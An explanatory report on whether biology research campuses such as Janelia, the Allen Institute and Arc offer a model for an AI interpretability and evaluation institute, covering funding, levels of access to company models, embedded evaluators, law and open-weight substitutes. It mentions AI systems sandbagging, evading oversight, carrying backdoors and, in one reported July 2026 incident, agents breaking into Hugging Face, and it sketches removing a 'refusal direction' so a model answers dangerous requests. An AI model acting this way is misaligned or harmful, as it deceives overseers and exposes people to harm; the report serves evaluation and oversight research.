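# What does not carry over from biology research campuses to an AI interpretability or evaluation institute

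## What biology campuses provide and what an AI institute would copy

A research campus is a standalone institute that funds its own scientists and gives them shared facilities on one site. Three well-known examples in biology are the Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia; the Allen Institute in Seattle; and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California. Their founders started all three with private money because they thought universities and government grants left some important research undone.

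Donors who want to build a large institute for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, may base it on these campuses. Its two main kinds of work would be interpretability, which is research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and evaluation, which is testing what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work. Like much of biology, both depend on tools that take specialists a long time to build. But the model being studied is usually a company's product, and that may change which features of the campuses are worth copying.

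### Who pays for the campuses, and how much

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a medical research charity, opened Janelia in 2006 and funds all of its research. Weir's *Janelia Farm staffing up* described the new site as a $500 million facility. An undated Janelia fact sheet gives an operating budget of $130 million a year and about 600 employees. In fiscal 2025 the campus had 27 group leaders and 16 senior group leaders, according to the tax filing reproduced in Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. The budget works out at roughly $3 million a year per leader, but their groups are small. Under the terms in Janelia's *Lead a lab at Janelia*, a group leader gets up to ten years, with a review at five, and money for two paid scientists at first and four later. Much of the budget must therefore go to people and equipment outside the individual labs.

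Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute in 2003 with his sister Jody Allen. He committed $100 million, and the first project was a public map of where each gene is active in the mouse brain, according to Allen Institute's *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research* (2003). A further $300 million in 2012 brought his total to half a billion dollars, according to Associated Press' *Paul Allen puts $300M in brain institute expansion* (2012). The institute's annual spending rose from $113.8 million in 2018, the year he died, to $270.7 million in 2024, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Allen Institute*. GeekWire reported in 2023 that the staff was on track to pass 800.

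Government grants made up 30% of the Allen Institute's revenue in 2024, according to Impala's *Allen Institute*. The institute organises its research in large units, each with a common programme, and donors often commit money to a unit for many years. GeekWire's *Allen Institute's big new bet* reports that the newest unit, which aims to develop gene therapies for brain diseases, has $400 million committed over 14 years. Half of that comes from a foundation that Allen's estate endowed and a quarter from the family of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

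Arc, the youngest of the three, launched in December 2021 with pledges of more than $650 million, according to The Lancet (2022). The entrepreneur Patrick Collison founded it with two scientists, Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu. Arc now reports more than 400 staff, 14 investigator laboratories and five technology centers, which are teams of professional technical staff. Its public profile lists the founding donors but no annual budget. If Arc spends as much per employee as Janelia does (about $217,000), it needs about $87 million a year, and the launch pledges would last between seven and eight years, close to one term for an Arc core investigator. In its launch statement, Arc promised to pay for core investigators' salaries, staff and projects for renewable eight-year terms, and said it expected their labs to grow to between 10 and 20 people.

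### Why the founders did not simply give more grants

When HHMI's leaders began planning Janelia in 1999, they objected to how biology research was funded. Most federal grants lasted three to five years, and applicants had to describe their planned research to a committee of other scientists. Projects that might fail or need eight years had little chance of funding. Gerald Rubin, Janelia's first director, told HHMI when the campus opened that such committees "tend to be very conservative".

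Arc's founders had the same complaint about fifteen years later. Hsu told The Lancet that writing grants can take more than half of a scientist's time. Arc's launch statement also cites Fast Grants, the same founders' earlier scheme to fund research during the Covid pandemic. Nearly 80% of its recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend all their existing funding freely. Scientists who sought out a flexible scheme may dislike restrictions more than most, so the share among all scientists is probably lower.

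Tool-building fares especially badly under this system. A new sensor or microscope can require chemists, physicists, programmers and biologists to work together. Universities tend to keep them in separate departments and judge them on individual work. Companies do bring them together, but have to make something they can sell. The Arc founders add that academic science rewards novelty, so people who are good at making existing tools reliable struggle to find lasting posts, and many leave for industry and take their know-how with them.

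Rubin looked for places that had avoided these troubles and settled on the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in England and AT&T's Bell Laboratories in the United States. Both kept research groups small, and group leaders did experiments themselves. At each, a single sponsor paid for everything and did not allow applications for outside grants. Janelia adopted all of these practices and added an explicit aim of building tools for other laboratories.

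### How Janelia built one tool

GCaMP is a family of proteins that let a microscope record when a nerve cell fires. Calcium rushes into the firing cell, and the protein lights up when it binds the calcium. Before such proteins existed, neuroscientists injected dyes so toxic that they could image an animal's brain only once. In 1997 the chemist Roger Tsien and colleagues made the first sensor that an animal's own cells could produce from an added gene. It solved the toxicity problem but was less accurate than the dyes, and improvement was slow because chemists might wait years for a biologist to try a new version in a living brain.

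Janelia put scientists who build tools and scientists who use them in one building. Loren Looger, a protein engineer, altered an existing sensor step by step and passed the results to colleagues who studied flies and mice, and to one laboratory elsewhere that studied worms. This work produced GCaMP3, which differed from its predecessor in only four amino acids and was about three times as bright, according to Janelia Research Campus' *An Outsider's Perspective*. Because Janelia funded its labs internally, they could take up the work without first winning a grant.

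A small lab could not go much further. Protein engineers had typically tested ten to twenty variants carefully, Looger told HHMI (2013), and finding a good sensor might require testing many more. Looger and three other lab heads therefore formed GENIE, a project team with its own scientific staff. The team used a series of increasingly slow and demanding tests, first measuring the glow of many proteins in small glass containers, then trying candidates in nerve cells, and finally testing the best in living mice, flies and zebrafish. After screening about a thousand variants, it produced GCaMP6, which gave signals seven times stronger than earlier versions and was more sensitive than the dyes.

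GENIE still works this way. Its director and screening manager describe the division of labour in Janelia Research Campus' *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025). A lab invents a prototype, the team improves it, the campus's support staff help to make and screen the variants, and biology labs get the sensor early in return for testing it in animals. For a recent sensor of the brain chemical glutamate, the team screened more than 9,000 variants. The support staff belong to the shared facilities, which also provide electron microscopy, animal care, software and custom-made instruments to every group on campus. A lab of three people can do ambitious experiments because it does not have to run these services itself.

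In *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), Rubin and O'Shea explain that the campus did not originally have project teams and added them after finding that small labs often could not scale up their tools. (Erin O'Shea was HHMI's president at the time.) They also report that without pressure from managers, a campus returns to ordinary academic habits, putting more effort into successful programmes and individual credit and less into risky joint work. Janelia's managers applied strong pressure in June 2026, when they changed the direction of its research (McMurray, 2026, *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*).

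Other laboratories certainly want Janelia's tools. By 2019 Addgene, a service that stores and ships DNA for researchers, had sent out more than 4,800 copies of GCaMP genes from Janelia. This demand is better evidence that the model works than the campus's praise for itself, but it doesn't show that the money did more good at Janelia than it would have done elsewhere. In 2001 HHMI could instead have funded 60 more scientists at universities, on top of the 300 it already supported. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia did things nobody else would have done in the same period, but they concede that its impact will remain difficult to compare with that of academic labs. The case for funding this model is therefore strongest where a field lacks a shared tool, and weaker for research in general.

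### What the same arrangement would look like in AI

In principle, an AI institute could copy this arrangement almost unchanged. A small group would invent a method for looking inside models or testing them, a project team of engineers would make it robust, and everyone would share computers and support staff. Whether that works depends on what the researchers need to have at hand.

Researchers at an AI institute first need a model to study. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and inspect the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The companies that develop the strongest models keep the weights private and sell only the use of the models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

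In a typical interpretability study, a researcher might investigate why a chat model refuses dangerous requests. The researcher gives the model a few hundred dangerous requests and a few hundred harmless ones, and for each request records the model's internal state at some point in the computation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for dangerous ones gives a candidate "refusal direction". The researcher then removes that direction while the model is running. If *h* is the internal state and *r* is the direction, scaled to length one, the edited state is *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*. If the edited model now answers dangerous requests, and adding *r* makes the original model refuse harmless ones, the researcher has evidence that the direction helps cause refusals and is not merely correlated with them.

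A typical evaluation might measure how long a programming job the model can finish without help, and no step requires looking inside the model. The researcher collects a hundred or more tasks and pays skilled programmers to do them while being timed. The model attempts every task several times on an isolated computer, and a program scores the results. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researcher fits a curve, for example *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log *t*))), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to match the results. The main result is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, where log *t* = *a*/*b*.

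The two studies call for quite different things on the desk:

| | Interpretability: the refusal study | Evaluation: the programming study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, or a service that lets outsiders read and edit internal states | Permission to send requests and read the answers |
| Computing | Enough GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run) to hold the whole model in memory | A budget for tokens, the pieces of text by which companies price model use, and ordinary computers for the tasks |
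| Material | Matched sets of dangerous and harmless requests | Tasks that the model has not met in training, with human times and scoring programs |
| People | Engineers who know how the model is built | Task writers, programmers to set the human times, and readers to check for cheating |

Researchers classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access they see only its outputs, as a paying customer does. With grey-box access they also see some of its internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. With white-box access they can see all of the internals and retrain the model. The programming study needs only black-box access, but the refusal study requires seeing and changing the model's internal states. Some evaluations also need white-box access. For example, a tester who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights has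 to try retraining the model to drop its safeguards.

Neuroscientists spent decades working to get a clear signal out of living cells, with tools such as GCaMP. An AI researcher who has a model's weights can read every internal value exactly, as often as needed, though working out what the values mean is still hard. Without the weights, a researcher may be unable to read any of them, and better engineering at the institute won't change that if the model's owner refuses access.

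### Four differences to test

AI research may differ from biology in at least four ways that matter to a campus. These are inferences from how the biology campuses work, and they may affect interpretability and evaluation differently.

No company owns the fruit fly, and a stock center has sent Janelia's genetically modified fly lines to 1,500 laboratories. But an AI company can refuse access to a frontier model, attach conditions, or withdraw permission halfway through a project. A founder has to know how much research that would stop, and whether open-weight models or models trained at the institute could replace the missing ones.

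Secrecy could matter even more, because the campuses share so much of their work. The Allen Institute publishes its brain maps, and Janelia had sent fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories by 2019. Konermann told The Lancet that she hoped secure funding would free Arc's scientists from the need to hide results before publication. An AI institute may hold findings that would help an attacker and trade secrets that belong to companies. It is unclear how much it could still publish, or whether groups that have signed agreements with rival companies could share a corridor.

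Scientists at Janelia also have to be near the costly resources they share, which include microscopes, animals and the experts who look after them. In AI the shared resource is mainly compute, the processing power used to train, run and study models. An institute can rent it from a distant data centre, so it is not obvious that a common site is worth its price. The contrast with biology may also be fading, since HHMI has committed $500 million over ten years to AI projects.

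How long a funder should commit depends partly on how fast the object of study changes. Mouse neurons worked the same way in 2013 as in 1997, so each new version of GCaMP could build on what biologists had learned with the last. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and results about one model may not hold for its successor. If they don't, a researcher on an eight-year appointment could see the models they were hired to explain replaced many times. A method for reading internal states might still work on new models, but evaluation scores would have to be measured again for each one.

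## Obtaining access to models that companies control

A biology campus can easily buy mice from a commercial breeder or order flies from a stock center, then breed as many as it needs. The supplier usually has no say in the experiments and cannot take back the offspring. Copying a frontier model's weights is even easier than breeding flies, but usually only the company that trained the model has them. An institute therefore needs the company's permission to study the model before release or to examine its internals at any time.

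Biologists ran into the same obstacle with genetically modified crops. In February 2009, 26 specialists in corn insects complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency that seed buyers had to sign agreements barring research without the seed company's consent. As a result, they wrote, "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They withheld their names because they feared the companies would stop cooperating with them (Pollack, 2009, *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*). Pollack also reported that Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota had to stop a study comparing three companies' insect-resistant corn when one of them, Syngenta, withdrew its permission.

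Scientists and seed companies settled the dispute by negotiation, without a new law. The American Seed Trade Association, which represents the companies, drew up principles supporting independent research on seed already on sale. Companies also signed general licences with universities, so scientists there no longer had to ask permission for each experiment. Companies can therefore control access to living things too, and biology and AI differ here in degree. But the settlement covered seed that any farmer could buy. A similar agreement in AI would protect research on released models, most of which an institute can do already. It would not give the institute access to unreleased models or to the internals of released ones.

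### Three dimensions of access

Companies that let outsiders study their models usually give them only part of the access a thorough study needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but an interpretability team would have to negotiate over the same three things.

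One scale classes access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Evaluators who retrain a model on their own examples through a service that the company runs have grey-box access on this scale. They need white-box access to also choose what the retraining rewards.

A company might share information, in varying detail, about its training data, the setup of the finished product, its own test results and its safeguards. For its tests, it might give only a yes-or-no assurance, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave the minimum to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, by confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Anthropic shared more when METR reviewed one of its risk reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of an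 internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Generous access in one respect rarely makes up for poor access in another. Evaluators with black-box access, for example, would struggle to find a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger) even if the company showed them all of its training data. Detailed documents are also of little use to evaluators who have only a few days to read them.

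### What evaluators can detect at each level

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels 1 to 3, or AL1 to AL3.

At AL1, evaluators get black-box access before release. They can also test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tells them which sensitive topics the training data covered and how its safeguards work. Evaluators can then find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate how dangerous the model's abilities are. The chain of thought helps them tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is declining to do it. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so they may miss a dangerous ability because nobody thought of the right prompt. AL1 is proposed for minor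 updates and low-risk models.

AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can retrain the model on their own data, change how it picks its words, and see the probabilities it assigned to them. Seeing the probabilities saves a lot of work. Suppose a model gives the dangerous answer to a yes-or-no question once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers must ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one at least once, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of both answers may need to ask only once. Retraining brings out abilities that safety training has hidden, which gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. The paper recommends AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

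AL3 adds white-box access, the contents of the training datasets and the company's full internal test reports. Evaluators can then examine a model's internal states for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). They can also alter those states to see whether the model shows a dangerous behaviour that no prompt had produced. This level probably gives the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from open-weight models. According to the paper, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

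According to the paper, companies could safely offer AL2 now. That would help an institute's evaluators much more than its interpretability researchers. AL2 includes probabilities and retraining but no internal states, so the study of refusals described earlier would still be impossible. An interpretability group needs the model access that AL3 provides, but it could often do without the confidential documents.

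### How long evaluators get

The scale for time runs from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Companies have often given evaluators time near the bottom of that range. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no company that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

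With three weeks or less of access, evaluators mostly run tests they already have. They seldom have time to design new ones, build the software that lets a model use tools, or repeat a failed run. An institute that relied on such short access would have to develop and rehearse its tests on other models in advance. A permanent team like Janelia's GENIE would suit that work well.

Giving visiting evaluators more time also has drawbacks. The company must assign staff to supervise them and may have to delay the release. If it keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators may test something quite different from the product customers receive.

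Some periods of access have since grown longer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, for six weeks and Apollo Research for four months. Both groups will have more to study, because their work will cover how OpenAI trains and tests its models as well as the models themselves.

### Which questions need which access

An institute can avoid a lot of negotiation by asking for only the access it needs to answer its question. The table applies the levels of access to five examples.

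| Research question | Least access that answers it | Where an institute might get it |
|---|---|---|
| How long a programming job can a released model finish? (evaluation) | Black-box, after release | The public interface |
| Could an unreleased model help a novice make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed? (evaluation) | AL1, with refusals and filters switched off | A testing agreement with the company, or work for a government body |
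| Could someone bring back a dangerous ability by retraining the model on a small dataset? (evaluation) | The retraining part of AL2 | A testing agreement, or a public retraining service if the company sells one |
| Which internal states make the model refuse a request? (interpretability) | The white-box part of AL3 | A placement inside the company |
| Did the model try to evade oversight while the company was training or using it? (evaluation) | Saved versions from training, training records and monitoring logs | A placement inside the company |

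Only the programming study needs no special permission, though an institute could also investigate refusals without permission if it accepted an open-weight model as a substitute.

The question about evading oversight does not fit neatly into the three levels, because it concerns what happened inside the company over several months. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final version just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers all the models it runs, or how its staff respond to a warning.

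### Who can end each arrangement

The simplest way to get access is to pay for a released model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public products and public information. The company can still end a study by closing the researcher's account or retiring the model, and nobody else can repeat the work on a retired model. Safety research can also look like misuse, because it often involves asking a model for dangerous things. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to adopt safe harbours, which are rules that protect researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

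To test a model before release, an institute has to sign an agreement with the company. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and note that the developer can strongly influence the timing and scope of the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports the four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow. An institute that takes this route therefore gives up some of its freedom to choose questions, which was one of the main things that Janelia's founders wanted to protect. The company can also end the relationship simply by not inviting the institute to test its next model.

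Companies have recently begun to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months. Early in 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Four companies also let METR study their strongest internal models in a pilot that began in February. In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

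OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

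The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* leave most decisions to OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. It provides a handful of models, including at least one it uses only internally, along with selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. If Transluce objects, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

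A company can also shrink a placement without ending it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research said in December that OpenAI had narrowed their four-month pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo secured the right to explain such limits publicly. That right puts some pressure on OpenAI, but it does not let Apollo do the work that the limits prevent.

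Interpretability researchers have so far gained access on different terms. Goodfire's staff will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues had not found in any earlier arrangement. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. An institute's interpretability group might get similar access if it helped a company solve the company's problems, but it would then have less time for questions that matter to the field and not to the company.

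Placements are also small. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, about as many as one Janelia lab. Even with placements at three companies, an institute of Janelia's size would need other work for most of its staff, so a founder should not hire dozens of people whose projects depend on unreleased models.

Government bodies sometimes get access that private groups do not. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies gave them several versions of their filters, details of how the safeguards worked and lists of known weaknesses. But these tests also depended on the companies' cooperation, and even as a government body, the British institute got no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company can end such an arrangement by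 refusing the next test, or the government can end it by changing its priorities. A private institute has no claim to this access, though it could lend staff to a government body or work for it under contract.

### What the law requires

A legal duty to provide access would be the most secure route, because a company could not end it on its own. Current laws impose some duties on AI companies, but none gives a private institute the right to examine a model of its choice.

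The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to give outside scientists access to their models. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model and either evaluate it itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An institute's scientists could serve as those experts, but they would be acting for the Commission and answering its questions.

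The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the law, is more specific. Charnock and colleagues report that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and access to its chain of thought.

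How much access is "appropriate" is open to argument. The Code refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which the paper matches to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This would make AL1 the minimum for signatories, but it is an interpretation, not a ruling. An institute can apply to be one of the outside evaluators, but the company decides whether it qualifies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, so a company can comply by reporting that it used none. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, describes a duty to regularly engage independent evaluators as going further than the laws of California and New York.

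Under that proposal, each frontier developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The deadline would be six months after the rules took effect, and the evaluator could have no financial ties to the company, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one. This may be the most valuable part for an institute, because a company could not easily keep out a critic if someone else chose the evaluator.

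Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for US legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- slower development at the frontier

A law built on this outline would require companies to host evaluators, which Anthropic now does by choice, but it would not automatically entitle any particular institute to be hosted. Such a law is not close to passing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

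The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

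Even a mandatory test can be weak if the tester lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that, under one proposed framework, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any of them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The Institute also questioned the use of private assessors, suggesting that government staff might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier companies to examine. If lawmakers agreed, mandatory testing could leave a private institute with no more access than before.

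### Why companies limit access, and what might change their minds

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access, the most serious of which is theft. Even modest access can reveal more than it seems to. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final internal state, a list of *d* numbers, by a fixed table of weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but all the lists lie in a space of only *d* dimensions. An evaluator who collects more than *d* complete lists can work out *d*, which indicates the model's size and is often kept secret. Researchers have already done this with probabilities returned by commercial models. White-box access could allow an evaluator to reconstruct parts of the model.

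Another worry is that evaluators learn which prompts defeat the safeguards, and criminals could use those prompts if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Someone who works with several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Providing access also takes up the time of the company's staff, who must set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release, when they are busiest.

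Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. In the refusal study, for example, a researcher could submit a direction to remove and receive the edited model's answers. For more sensitive work, evaluators can come to the company's offices, read documents in a secure room and use accounts that expire automatically. The company can limit each person to the material needed for the job and log what they open. Confidentiality agreements provide a legal remedy if something leaks. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the burden on staff.

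Some newer tools are not ready. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, lets an evaluator run a test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. But everyone must still be online at the same time, and such methods remain too slow for routine use on large models. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, according to how far an auditor must trust what the company says. They judge that the upper two are not yet technically and organisationally feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

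They also point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. This is a fair answer to the claim that outside access is too dangerous. But large companies let in financial auditors because the law makes them, and they let in buyers and security firms because they want a sale or a service. Better security removes a reason to refuse an institute without giving the company a reason to accept. (Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI companies, so they have an interest in wider access.)

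Private funding could help here. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. An evaluation firm that depends on fees from AI companies may struggle to meet that standard. An institute with its own money can meet it more easily, provided its donors neither made that money from shares in the companies it hopes to examine nor still hold such shares.

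## Using open-weight or institute-trained models instead

An institute can avoid asking companies for permission by downloading an open-weight model or training one itself. Downloading costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But the best open-weight models are different models from the best closed ones, and weaker. How useful they are to the institute depends on how much weaker they are and on whether it is studying AI models in general or one company's model.

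### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model scored 368.

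Such figures depend on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. An average is more useful for planning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index of many tests to calculate the gap for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The gap averaged four months, up from an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

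Epoch used a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up with a closed one. It re-estimated all the scores from many random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months.

The real gap is probably wider. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of them private, meaning developers cannot see the questions. It puts the gap at four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, which these comparisons cannot include.

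The gap also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For the length of job a model can finish, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle jobs about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.7, times as long as open-weight models can.

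An institute could reasonably plan on a gap of four to six months in general ability, and up to ten months on tasks that developers could not prepare for. It would also rely on companies to keep releasing weights and on governments to allow it. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

### Which questions a substitute can answer

A lag of a few months hardly matters when the question is whether a method works. An open-weight model may even be the better choice, because researchers can train in the behavior that the method is supposed to detect. For example, a team testing a method for detecting sandbagging can retrain one copy of the model to fail chemistry questions on purpose, leave another copy alone, and see whether the method can tell them apart. With a closed model, nobody knows whether it is sandbagging, so a negative result could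 mean either that it isn't or that the method missed it.

Open-weight models also suit questions about what different models have in common. A researcher who wants to know whether every chat model has a refusal direction needs models from many developers, and a placement inside one company provides only that company's. (The largest open-weight models need many GPUs, so an institute's groups would probably share one running copy.)

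Some evaluations need no substitute because they study the risks of open-weight models themselves. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. An evaluator can measure this threat by doing the same thing first, on the day of release, without signing anything.

But an open-weight model cannot show whether a company's unreleased model is safe. The two differ in their training data, safeguards and monitoring, so Kimi's refusal to help with a weapon is not evidence that Claude will refuse. A weaker model also cannot show dangers that appear only with greater ability. An open-weight model may reach that ability six months later, but by then the company will have released its own model and perhaps replaced it.

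The restriction therefore falls mostly on evaluation groups, which still need a company's consent for the work donors may want most, warning of a danger before a model is released. An interpretability group can do nearly all of its work on methods without any company's consent.

### How Arc built a model and let others examine it

Arc, a biology campus, has already trained a large model of its own, Evo 2. It works like a language model, but it predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next piece of text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two main versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The larger version trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms across all of life.

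By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Evo 2 took 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.25 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese open-weight language model from the end of 2024, took about 50% more. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24, less than three times Evo 2's total. So a nonprofit campus can afford training on a scale not far below that of good open-weight language models, at least if someone helps with the computers.

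According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Arc did have help from NVIDIA, which provided access to more than 2,000 H100 GPUs through its cloud service for several months of training. Renting 2,000 GPUs for three months at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $11 million, or 8% of Janelia's annual budget.

Arc then worked with Goodfire to find out what the model had learned. Whenever Evo 2's smaller version reads a letter of DNA, its internal state at each layer, or stage of the computation, is a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. To pull the concepts apart, the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It turns the internal state *x* into a much longer list *f* of 32,768 numbers, known as features,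 sets nearly all of them to zero, and tries to rebuild *x* from the rest:

*f* = TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

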